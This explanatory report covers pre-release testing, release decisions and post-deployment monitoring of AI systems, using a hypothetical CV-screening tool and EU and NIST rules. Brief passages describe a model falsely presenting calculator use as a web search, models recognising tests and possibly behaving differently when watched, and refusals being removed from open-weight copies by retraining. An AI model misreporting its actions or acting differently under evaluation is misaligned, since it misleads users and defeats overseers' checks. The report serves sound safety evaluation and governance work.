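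Unrepresentative data can make the calculation worthless. Suppose that 1 applicant in 1,000 sends a scanned certificate and that the tool misreads 1 scan in 20, so the overall rate is 1 in 20,000. If the company tests only digital files, it will never find the fault, even with ten million cases.

A tester who suspects that the tool misreads scans can find the fault with a small test. If the tool misreads 1 scan in 20, a sample of 59 scans has a 95% chance of containing at least one misreading, whereas a random sample of applications would need about 60,000 for the same chance. This is the practical reason to identify carefully which documents might confuse the tool before testing it. Testing scans separately also reveals that applicants who send them face a 5% risk of wrongful rejection, which the average failure rate conceals.

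The formula also counts only failures that someone notices. If reviewers check the results against the text the tool extracted, they will mark a rejection caused by a misread certificate as correct.

### Deciding whether to release

After testing, someone has to decide whether up to 30 wrongful rejections a day is acceptable. Article 9 requires only that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges it or to whom it must be acceptable. The duties fall on the developer, so in practice the company decides. The recital adds that developers should justify and document significant decisions, which at least gives an inspector a record to review.

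This gap predates the Act's high-risk rules. Ee and colleagues examined the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 and found room for further commitments or laws, including on pre-deployment reviews that depend on the results of the risk assessment. Without such reviews, a company can assess risks thoroughly and still release on schedule, whatever the assessment found.

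Before testing starts, the company should name the person who will decide whether to release the system. That person needs the authority to stop a launch, should not have built the system, and should not earn a bonus for releasing it on time. A firm of six people may have nobody who meets all these conditions, in which case a director can decide with written advice from someone outside the firm.

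A refusal need not end the project. For the screening tool, it might read: "We will not release the tool for scanned documents. It misread 31 of 600 scans. We will reconsider when it has handled 300 new scans without an error. Until then, recruiters will read all scans themselves." About 1 applicant in 1,000 submits a scan, which comes to about 100 documents a day across all customers, so the refusal adds little work. By the rule of three, 300 scans without an error would lower the upper bound on the error rate to 1%, or one person a day. This decision includes a reason, a condition for reversing it and an interim arrangement. "More testing required" includes none of these and is easy to overrule the week before a launch.

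If the company can't reduce the risk to a level the decision-maker will accept, the tool does not meet Article 9, and the company must keep it off the market. Developers of the most capable models tie some of these decisions to capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A standard test asks each question once and records a pass or a fail. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, a more informative test is possible. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, estimate how likely each question is to produce the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A question that draws out dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts will nearly always pass a standard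 test, but estimating its elicitation probability, 0.001, would reveal the risk.

The researchers convert each question's probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. They take the ten highest scores, which belong to the worst questions in the test set, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect these points to lie roughly on a straight line. The researchers extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 to predict how dangerous the worst of 100,000 questions will be, even if the test contained only 1,000.

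Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The prompts were designed to extract instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000.

Across all settings, the new method was off by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. How often a method underestimates the danger matters more to a developer than its average error, because an underestimate can lead to the release of an unsafe system, whereas an overestimate usually leads to extra work.

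The researchers also found that the total risk can be high even when no single question is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while widely used models answer billions of questions a day. They also assumed that future questions would resemble the test questions, which is doubtful for misuse because attackers change their approach when one fails. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, a few unusual questions in the test set can change its slope.

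For the screening tool, the company could run each of 1,000 CVs 100 times and record how often the tool misreads it. A CV that the tool misreads 3 times in 100 would probably have passed a single test. But repeated runs help only if the misreading varies between runs. If the tool always misreads a certain kind of scan and reads everything else correctly, repeated runs add nothing, and the company will find the failure only if its sample contains that kind of scan.

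### Rehearsing a release on past conversations

A developer that already has a product in use can make its tests more realistic by replaying past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The researchers remove identifying details from past conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a second model counts the known kinds. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations to see how well the first count predicted the result.

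The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Some kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. For the kinds that OpenAI's standard test of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard test.

The simulation did less well when compared with the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer than the previous model's rates in only 11 of 20 categories, and they were no better on average. This was partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in 8. Developers mainly want a warning of changes, so the result is still useful, though weaker than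 the 92% suggests.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this to the user as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Still, a retrospective audit showed that the method would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release.

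OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The screening tool's fault is ten times more common than this limit, so a large enough replay of old applications should expose it if somebody checks the results against the original documents. A company releasing its first product has no past traffic of its own to replay, so it would have to ask employers for applications they received before they bought the tool, and address the applicants' privacy.

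Outside evaluators face the same obstacle because, as OpenAI acknowledges, companies usually cannot share private conversations. Its researchers therefore tried using 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough for an outsider to notice a large change.

Simulation is harder when a system acts through other software. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a test of customer-service agents in which simulated customers held 100 conversations in under ten minutes. The test exposed failed calls to other programs and a server set up without a component it needed. But it used stand-ins that returned invented responses in place of every program that could change a customer's records, so it did not cover delays, stored data or side effects in the real systems. A similar test of the screening tool could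 show that it reaches the right decision about an applicant, but not that the employer's software then sends the right letter.

### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also helps because a model may be able to tell an artificial test from real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify material as one or the other, the model labelled real conversations as tests 5.4% of the time and replayed ones 5.1% of the time. It labelled traditional tests, such as sets of programming problems made up mainly of synthetic examples, as tests almost 100% of the time.

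These figures show that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it behaves differently as a result. For evidence of changed behaviour, OpenAI relies on earlier research in which models reasoned in writing about what a test was for, what the evaluator might like and whether they would get caught. Williams and colleagues likewise treat the change in behaviour as an established problem and do not measure its size. The evidence here that models can recognise tests is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much this distorts safety results.

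Even a modest effect would undermine the rule of three, which is valid only if the system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it can pass any number of tests, and each pass lowers the calculated upper bound on its failure rate without changing the real rate.

The screening tool probably misreads scans just as often when it recognises a test, since it isn't choosing to misread them. But recognising a test could affect whether it discriminates, and a language model could easily recognise the usual bias check because the two CVs are nearly identical. The company would get a more trustworthy result by changing one detail in real applications and submitting the two versions separately, mixed in with ordinary ones.

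### Grok and the duty to assess before launch

All these methods depend on the company assessing the feature. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users had Grok undress children and place them in sexualised positions, and that it produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Users needed only a picture and a few words. A tester who tried the obvious requests would probably have found the problem within an hour, unlike a 1-in-20,000 fault.

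The Digital Services Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) requires very large online platforms to assess systemic risks, such as harm to fundamental rights, including children's rights. They must do this at least once a year and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The second requirement is stricter than a yearly assessment alone, but the platform is the first to judge whether a new feature is likely to have a critical impact, and it can hardly know this without assessing the feature.

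On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service, and whether X sent it a risk report on those functions before launch. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised". PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* notes that opening an investigation does not prejudge its outcome.

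Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The law covers a platform's "related systems" as well as the platform itself, which matters because a platform might argue that its chatbot is a separate service. Vergnolle examined the three variants of Grok that the company offers and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so it belonged in the reports either way.

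X's 2026 report discusses AI-made intimate images, but Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that it treats them mostly as content that people make elsewhere and bring to the platform. If X drew up its list of risks that way, even very good testing would have focused on the wrong risk.

The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published any preliminary findings on Grok. The €120 million fine on X in late 2025 (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*) came from an earlier investigation and concerned matters such as the platform's blue checkmarks.

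The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. On 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it announced its provisional conclusion that Meta had not adequately assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can still reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the Grok case takes as long to reach this stage, X will receive preliminary findings in the second half of 2028, more than two and a half years after users made the images.

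## Writing the post-deployment plan before release

Testing put an upper bound of 30 a day on wrongful rejections by the CV-screening tool, so the company that built it has to prepare for faults it has not found. A post-deployment plan sets out how the company will notice harm, who will act on it, and what employers and applicants will do in the meantime.

### What the company has to build and agree first

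Much of the plan depends on what the software can do. Unless the tool records the text it extracts from each certificate, nobody can later trace the applicants whose certificates it misread. The company needs a separate switch to stop automatic rejections for scanned documents alone, or it will have to turn off the whole tool or leave it running. Rolling back to an earlier version works only if the company has kept that version and that version can still read the current data.

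Other parts of the plan depend on customers. The employer sends the rejection letter, so it has to agree to tell applicants about the tool and where to complain. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with the most capable AI models, advises developers to write their right to restrict a system into their contracts. Without that clause, an employer that paid for uninterrupted service might treat a safety shutdown as a breach of contract. The framework also advises developers to agree backup arrangements with customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous.

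A system gets harder to withdraw the longer people use it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days because it produced made-up information. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. But an employer that bought the screening tool a year ago may no longer have the staff who used to read applications.

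The company also needs to set its thresholds before release. When a journalist calls about a wrongful rejection, the sales director can say exactly what a shutdown would cost, but nobody yet knows how many applicants the fault has affected, so waiting will seem reasonable. If the company agreed on a threshold months earlier, anyone who wants to keep the tool running has to justify ignoring it. The threshold may prove wrong, but the company can change it at a scheduled review and record why.

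There is little direct evidence that such preparation helps. O'Brien and colleagues cite Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who said preparation reduced red tape when the company had to repair its Bing chatbot, but he was describing his own company.

### The monitoring plan in Article 72

Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, developers cannot lawfully release such a system without a written plan for monitoring it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, requires developers to base their post-market monitoring on this plan and include it in the technical documentation, the file in which they show that the system complies. Article 11 requires developers to complete that file before they place the system on the market or put it into service, and to keep it up to date.

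The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and last for the system's lifetime. Developers may collect data from operators or other sources, and must analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems where relevant. For example, if the screening tool passes its results to a program that schedules interviews, the plan should cover both. The company also needs employers to agree to share data, which is easier to negotiate before they sign the contract.

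Developers whose products already have a monitoring plan under certain EU safety laws may add the AI Act's requirements to that plan if this gives equivalent protection. Banks that supply credit-scoring systems have a similar option.

The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding template, with a list of required contents, by 2 February 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* shows that the new wording instead calls for guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. Developers will be freer to choose their own format, but they lose the certainty of a binding list. The rules for recruitment systems begin three months after the new deadline, so a company that waits for the template will have only that long to write its plan, build the switches and renegotiate its contracts. According to the data policy think tank FPF (2026), the Commission will also issue guidelines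 on parts of the risk-management and quality-management articles, so developers may need to revise their plans more than once.

### What developers can use before the template arrives

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide in Spanish that advises developers to write the plan before they design the monitoring system and to use their risk assessment to choose what to measure. The plan should cover continuous monitoring, periodic tests, incident reports, communication, training and adaptation to change, with an independent evaluation if possible. The guide still gives the old deadline for the template, but AESIA intends to update the guide.

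In an example about staff promotions, AESIA recommends that people continue to assess some employees by hand, so that the company can compare their decisions with the system's. The screening company could ask employers to assess 1 application in 100 by hand. It has to arrange this before release, because once every employer relies on the tool, there will be no separate human decisions to compare.

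The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the outcomes an organisation should achieve under each. Under "manage", the organisation first decides whether development or deployment should proceed. It then ranks the risks, plans its responses and documents the residual risk for buyers and users.

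"Manage" also covers the period after release. The organisation needs a procedure for unforeseen risks, and it has to give people the responsibility and the means to disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. It monitors components from other suppliers, including the language model if the screening tool runs on another company's. The post-deployment plan includes user feedback, a way to appeal or override decisions, incident response, recovery, and retirement of the system.

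NIST's playbook *Manage* gives reasons to bypass or shut down a system, including a risk above the organisation's limit, a repair it cannot make, and an approaching danger that nobody can avert in time. NIST recommends setting thresholds for a shutdown, preparing backup systems, preserving evidence and deciding what a repaired system must achieve before it returns to use.

Ee and colleagues considered the NIST framework the most ready to adopt of three approaches to managing the risks of advanced AI, but noted that organisations may find it hard to decide which activities matter most. The framework also contains no error rates or deadlines, so developers have to set their own. They can't simply copy an established method either, since best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage, according to *NIST AI 800-4* (Kahra, Steed and colleagues, 2026).

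The framework is also changing. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" (SI stands for super intelligence). The draft's diagram still includes "Manage". A developer in the EU who adopts the new version should check how it treats discrimination, because the AI Act requires developers to manage risks to fundamental rights regardless of what the American text omits.

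### A plan that staff can follow

For each risk, a usable plan specifies the signal that would reveal it, the threshold, the action to take, the person with authority to take it, the time allowed and the fallback for users. The entries below are examples.

| Risk | Signal | Threshold | Action | Who decides | Time allowed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misreads documents | Staff compare 200 rejections a day with the original files | Two wrongful rejections in ten days | Stop automatic rejections for the affected type of document | Head of quality | 4 hours | Recruiters read those documents |
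| The tool treats women or disabled applicants worse | Each week, staff submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ in one detail | Different decisions in more than five pairs | Restore the last version that passed | Head of compliance | 24 hours | Recruiters check every rejection until the older version is running |
| An employer uses the tool to choose whom to dismiss | A complaint, or a batch of CVs from the employer's own staff | One confirmed case | Suspend the employer's account | Legal director | 2 working days | The employer exports its open applications and reads them by hand |

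The first threshold has to be lower than the ten wrongful rejections a day that the company has decided to accept, because staff check only a sample of the rejections. Suppose the tool rejects 20,000 of its 100,000 applicants each day. At ten wrongful rejections a day, 1 rejection in 2,000 is wrong, so staff who check 200 a day will find a wrongful one about every ten days. If the plan told them to act when they found ten in a day, they would typically act only once the tool was wrongly rejecting about 1,000 people a day.

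With the threshold in the table, staff would detect a rate of 50 wrongful rejections a day within ten days about 96% of the time. A rate of five a day, which the company accepts, would cause a false alarm in about 9% of ten-day periods. If the company finds that there are too many false alarms, it can check more rejections.

The more time the plan allows for stopping a fault, the more people the fault can affect. If a system wrongly rejects ten people a day, a four-hour limit means one or two more wrongful rejections, while a one-week limit means 70.

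The fallback needs enough staff. If recruiters take two minutes to check each application, checking all 20,000 daily rejections takes about 667 hours, the work of 83 full-time recruiters. Checking only the roughly 100 scanned documents takes less than three and a half hours. Someone at the company is therefore more likely to use a switch that covers only scans, because customers can handle the extra work.

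Each decision-maker needs a deputy for nights and holidays. Some companies share the authority more widely. O'Brien and colleagues describe how any worker on a Toyota production line could stop it by pulling the Andon cord, and how Amazon similarly lets its support agents withdraw a defective product. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic action where people would be too slow, for example to stop a model from giving out instructions for a dangerous pathogen. People still need to be able to act when no threshold has been crossed, because the company may have chosen the wrong thresholds.

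The plan should also have a row for harms that nobody listed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest including general severity levels, temporary measures during an investigation, and a named person to alert. If the screening tool began sending applicants' medical details to the wrong employer, staff could then stop it without first agreeing which listed risk the problem resembled.

### Choosing a form of release

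A company can reduce risk through how it releases a system, because the release method affects how many people a fault can reach and whether the company can still intervene. The company could try the screening tool with one employer, expand in stages, or offer it to everyone as a hosted service, which runs on servers the company controls. It could also publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that others can run the model themselves.

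Let *r* be the failure rate and *n* the number of applications a day. Suppose *k* wrongful rejections have to occur before anyone notices the fault, and the company then takes *s* days to confirm and stop it. The average number of people wrongly rejected is

*k* + *r* × *n* × *s*.

The table uses the tool's real failure rate of 1 in 20,000 and assumes that *k* and *s* are both three.

| Form of release | Applications a day | Average time until the third wrongful rejection | People wrongly rejected before the company stops it | What the company can undo |
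|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited trial | 200 | 300 days | 3 | It can end the trial and recheck every decision |
| Staged expansion, at 10% of full use | 10,000 | 6 days | 4 or 5 | It can halt the expansion, and most employers still have their old process |
| Full hosted release | 100,000 | 14 hours | 18 | It can repair or switch off the tool for everyone, but some employers will have no other process |
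| Published weights | Unknown | Unknown | No limit | It can remove its own download and publish a repair, but cannot change other people's copies |

A small release reduces the number of people harmed while the company responds, but not *k*, the number harmed before anyone notices. A trial can also be too small to reveal much. This one has about a 41% chance of never triggering the fault in 90 days. Expanding to 10% reveals the fault far sooner and harms only one or two more people on average.

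The company can also lower *k*. During a trial, recruiters could decide every application themselves and compare their decisions with the tool's afterwards. The company would then learn about the fault without anyone losing a job because of it.

Before each expansion, the company should specify the results it needs to see. Otherwise, it will expand according to its sales schedule. It should also treat loosening limits on existing users as an expansion. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that, after a long period of safe use, lets users send its model more requests per hour. The change makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and some people use them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except customers with critical services.

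### Publishing the weights

Nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable". If the screening company published its document-reading model and later found that the model misread scans, the company could publish a repaired version, but it couldn't warn everyone who had the old one because it wouldn't know who they all were.

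Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can retrain a copy to remove its refusals, and filters on the developer's servers do not apply to copies running elsewhere. The developer therefore has to finish its safeguards before release. It can remove dangerous material from the training data and test what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model to cause harm. It can also offer the model as a hosted service first, because it can publish the weights later but can't reverse that decision.

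Publishing a model has several benefits. An employer can run an open model on its own computers without sending applicants' data to another company. Outside researchers can examine the model closely and repeat each other's tests on the same version. The developer can't withdraw or alter the copies, which makes a dangerous model hard to contain but also lets a hospital keep using a model it relies on if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its prices.

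Two results from August 2025 support releasing model weights under some conditions. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that the copy still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data, and the model then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such material.

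Both results have limits. OpenAI tested only one family of models, and a more capable model could fail the same test. The filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Open weights may also endanger other companies' systems. O'Brien and colleagues imagine another case in which attackers use a leaked model to develop ways around the filters on a stronger hosted model, forcing its developer to withdraw it.

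EU law may make some AI models' weights harder to publish. To stay outside the AI Act's new ban on sexual images made without consent, developers need safeguards that can prevent misuse and, where necessary, correct it. A developer who publishes an image model's weights can do a lot to prevent misuse, but has few ways to correct it in copies that others control.

### Whether to wait or learn from limited use

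Delaying release to run more tests brings diminishing returns. By the rule of three, the company has to double the number of tests it runs without a failure each time it wants to halve the upper bound on the failure rate. More of these tests won't reveal that recruiters misunderstand the tool's explanations. If the tool makes fewer mistakes than the recruiters it would assist, delay also lets avoidable mistakes continue.

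Limited use is a better way than laboratory testing to learn about harms that are minor, visible and easy to reverse, especially if they depend on how people behave. If the tool's explanations confuse recruiters, the company will probably learn more from a few weeks with one employer than from months of laboratory tests, and it can then rewrite the explanations.

More assessment before release is better when a harm would be severe, irreversible or hard to notice, or could reach many people at once. This applies to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since a single successful attempt may be catastrophic. It also applies to any model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because the developer cannot act on what it learns from their use.

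Discrimination in recruitment is a harder case. Each instance may be less severe than a death, but a rejected applicant can't see how the tool treated others and rarely gets the job later. Applicants also bear the risk while the employer saves money, and they have little say in whether to take part. The company should test for discrimination thoroughly before release and then run a trial in which recruiters make every decision.

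### How plans fail

Some plans don't say who is responsible for each task. If a plan says only that "the team will monitor performance", each member can assume that somebody else is doing it. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires developers to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Other developers can use the same approach. At the screening company, the head of quality could own the risk of misread documents while somebody outside that department checks the work. Assigning these roles will achieve little if nobody has time to check 200 rejections a day.

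Plans also commonly set a threshold without specifying what to do when it is crossed. In AESIA's promotion example, an alert leads a team to discover that the system disadvantages employees of certain ethnic origins or genders. The team quickly develops and releases an update, but the example does not mention suspending the system first. Without a suspension, managers could keep using the biased results until the update was released. The plan needs to include an immediate measure as well as a lasting repair.

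A company may also discover during an incident that its rollback doesn't work. The new version may store applications in a format the old one cannot open, or the only engineer with the password may be on holiday. Before release, the company should restore the old version on a copy of the system, process a day's applications, and time the procedure from the call to the person who must approve it. If the procedure takes nine hours and the plan allows four, the company has to speed up the rollback or find a quicker way to stop the rejections while the rollback runs.

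## Monitoring a system in use and reassessing it when it changes

Once employers start using the CV-screening tool, about five of the 20,000 applicants it rejects each day are rejected wrongly. Nobody at the company knows about these mistakes, and nothing distinguishes the five from the other rejected applicants. The company has to find such mistakes, notice if they become more common, and recognise when the tool has changed so much that the original assessment no longer describes it.

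In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list what makes monitoring hard. They held three workshops in 2025 for about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the findings by theme. Workshop participants complained of high costs and a shortage of qualified staff. How people use and understand AI systems came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which suggests that researchers have neglected that side of monitoring. The report only lists problems, so a developer can't learn from it how often monitoring fails or which method works best.

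### What each source of evidence misses

Staff can use logs to trace the people affected by a known fault, but logs alone rarely reveal a new one, because a rejection caused by a misread certificate looks like any other rejection in the log. The records may also be split between organisations. If the employer holds the original certificate, the screening company holds the extracted text and a third company runs the language model, someone has to match three sets of records to follow one application.

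In a random review, people check a random sample of decisions against the original documents. This can reveal faults that nobody predicted and gives an unbiased estimate of how common they are, but a small sample takes a long time to catch a rare fault. Reviewers also need to know the right answer. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that after deployment the right answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. The screening company's reviewers can find the right answer by checking whether a certificate shows the qualification. But a company that ranks applicants by how well they are expected to do the job never learns how the rejected ones would have done.

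An automated detector can check every decision, but usually only for the kinds of failure its designers anticipated. It should read the original file with different software from that used by the tool it checks, or it will repeat the tool's mistakes.

Complaints come directly from the people harmed, but few of them complain. If 1 in 200 rejected applicants does, the company receives 100 complaints a day, but only one every 40 days comes from somebody whose certificate the tool misread. Applicants are more likely to notice an error if the rejection letter gives a specific reason. Someone who has a forklift licence will know that something went wrong if the letter says "you do not have a forklift licence", but not if it says "we have decided not to proceed". Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute for complaints, since workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore such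 surveys unless they are unhappy.

Employers can observe things the developer cannot, such as whether recruiters read the tool's explanations. The AI Act also gives operators their own monitoring duties. But recruiters see the applicants who got through and have little reason to wonder about those who didn't. An employer that discovers a problem may also prefer not to report it, because the report could become evidence in a discrimination claim.

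Outside researchers and journalists have no such reason to stay silent. They can send matched applications to several employers and compare the results, but they lack inside access. In one exercise that Rao and colleagues describe, teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed. Public databases of AI incidents are limited because they depend heavily on news coverage. A newspaper might report that a tool rejected every applicant from one town, but probably not that it rejected one qualified warehouse worker.

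### How long it takes to find five failures a day

The time a method needs to find the fault depends on how many failures occur and what share of them it catches. If there are *f* failures a day and the method catches a share *c*, the average wait until the first catch is

1 / (*f* × *c*) days.

Suppose a system makes about 100,000 decisions a day, five of which are failures. Reviewing a random 1% of decisions would catch a failure every 1 / (5 × 0.01) = 20 days on average. A detector that catches 80% of failures would catch one every 1 / (5 × 0.8) = 0.25 days, or six hours. But if the detector also wrongly flags 0.5% of correct decisions, it would produce about 500 false alarms a day alongside four real ones.

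The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that failures occur at a steady rate day and night, reviewers recognise every failure they see and check each alert immediately, and each check takes two minutes. The last row also uses the earlier assumption that all five failures come from the 100 or so scanned certificates that applicants send each day.

| Method | Checks a day | Staff time a day | Average wait for the first failure | Average number wrongly rejected by then |
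|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of all decisions | 1,000 | 33 hours | 20 days | 100 |
| Random 1% of rejections | 200 | 7 hours | 20 days | 100 |
| Detector on all decisions | 504 | 17 hours | 6 hours | 1 or 2 |
| Detector on rejections only | 104 | 3.5 hours | 6 hours | 1 or 2 |
| Every scanned document | 100 | 3.3 hours | 5 hours | 1 |

The fault only causes rejections, so checking acceptances adds work without finding it any sooner. Limiting the random review to rejections cuts the work from about four full-time jobs to less than one. Limiting the detector to rejections too removes 400 false alarms a day, provided it is no more error-prone on rejections than on other decisions.

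A 1% review takes an average of 20 days to find its first failure, but there is a 37% chance that it finds none in that time and a 5% chance that it finds none in 60 days. If reviewers overlook half of the failures in their sample, the average doubles to 40 days.

The detector's six hours depend even more on staffing. Alerts also arrive at night and at weekends, so 17 hours of review work a day takes more than two full-time reviewers. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays. A single reviewer working eight hours every day can check only 240 of the 504 daily alerts. After two weeks, a new alert would wait about 15 days, and the detector would be hardly faster than random review. The reviewer would also see 125 false alarms for every real one, and after a month of that, anyone will start clicking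 "no problem" too quickly.

Cost is an obstacle to monitoring. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that customers may see no reason to pay extra for it, and that organisations may avoid it because it is expensive. A detector is of little use if the company that buys it doesn't pay anyone to read the alerts.

Staff should still review some applications at random, even with a good detector. The detector misses one failure a day, and the misses may not be random. If it can't read handwriting, it will miss every applicant with a handwritten certificate. A 1% review would find one of these missed cases only about every 100 days, but the alerts alone would never reveal them. To check whether the detector catches 80% of failures, staff can also add test applications with known errors and count how many it flags.

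Before release, the company accepted a limit of ten wrongful rejections a day. The system makes five, so finding one will usually not trigger the shutdown in the company's plan, but it gives staff a misread certificate to examine. If they notice that the certificate was a scan, they can start checking every scan, which takes half as long as the random review of rejections and catches all five failures a day.

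### Drift in the inputs, the answers and the users

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or performance. Suppose a tool reads photographed certificates. A popular phone app makes the certificates easier to photograph, and the number of scans rises from 100 to 200 a day. The tool hasn't changed and still misreads 1 scan in 20, but it now wrongly rejects ten people a day instead of five.

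The company could spot this by counting scans. The daily number would normally vary by about ten either way, so 200 would stand out on the first day. Random review would be much slower. In a month, a 1% sample would contain on average 1.5 wrongful rejections at the old rate and three at the new one, which is too small a difference to rely on. Counting inputs also takes little effort, since nobody has to work out the correct decision. But it shows only that something has changed, and some changes, such as a sudden rise in applications from nurses, might do no harm.

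Performance can also drift while the inputs stay the same. If a new law means that a certificate from 2015 no longer qualifies someone to drive a forklift, the tool will go on accepting it. Because the documents look the same as last year's, only someone who compares the tool's decisions with the current rules will notice the error.

Users also change their behaviour as they get used to a system, and participants in the NIST workshops asked how to document these changes. A recruiter who opened the original certificate in January may by June accept whatever the tool reports. The company can measure this by logging how often recruiters open the original file.

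An AI system can perform much worse on data that differ from those used to validate it. One example is Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version detected 67% of cases in its developers' validation data, but 41% in a separate group of 300 patients from two US centres. Scan quality explains part of the gap, because the software detected 55% on the detailed scans for which it is intended. The researchers compared different groups of patients, so these figures don't measure drift over time, but a hospital that switched to coarser scans might see a similar fall.

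To recognise drift, the company needs a baseline for comparison. Before release, it should record the share of scans, the mix of languages and the rejection rate for each type of document, and decide how large a change warrants investigation. Participants in the NIST workshops asked for such baselines and thresholds.

### What privacy and confidentiality hide from the developer

CVs contain addresses, career gaps and sometimes illnesses, and applicants sent them to an employer, not to a software company. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Removing names may not be enough, because the time and details of an activity can still identify someone, such as the only person who applied for a particular job on a given day.

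Under Article 72 of the AI Act, as shown on the AI Act Service Desk, the duty to collect data does not cover sensitive operational data from law-enforcement authorities. A company that supplies software to the police may therefore never see the cases in which the software went wrong.

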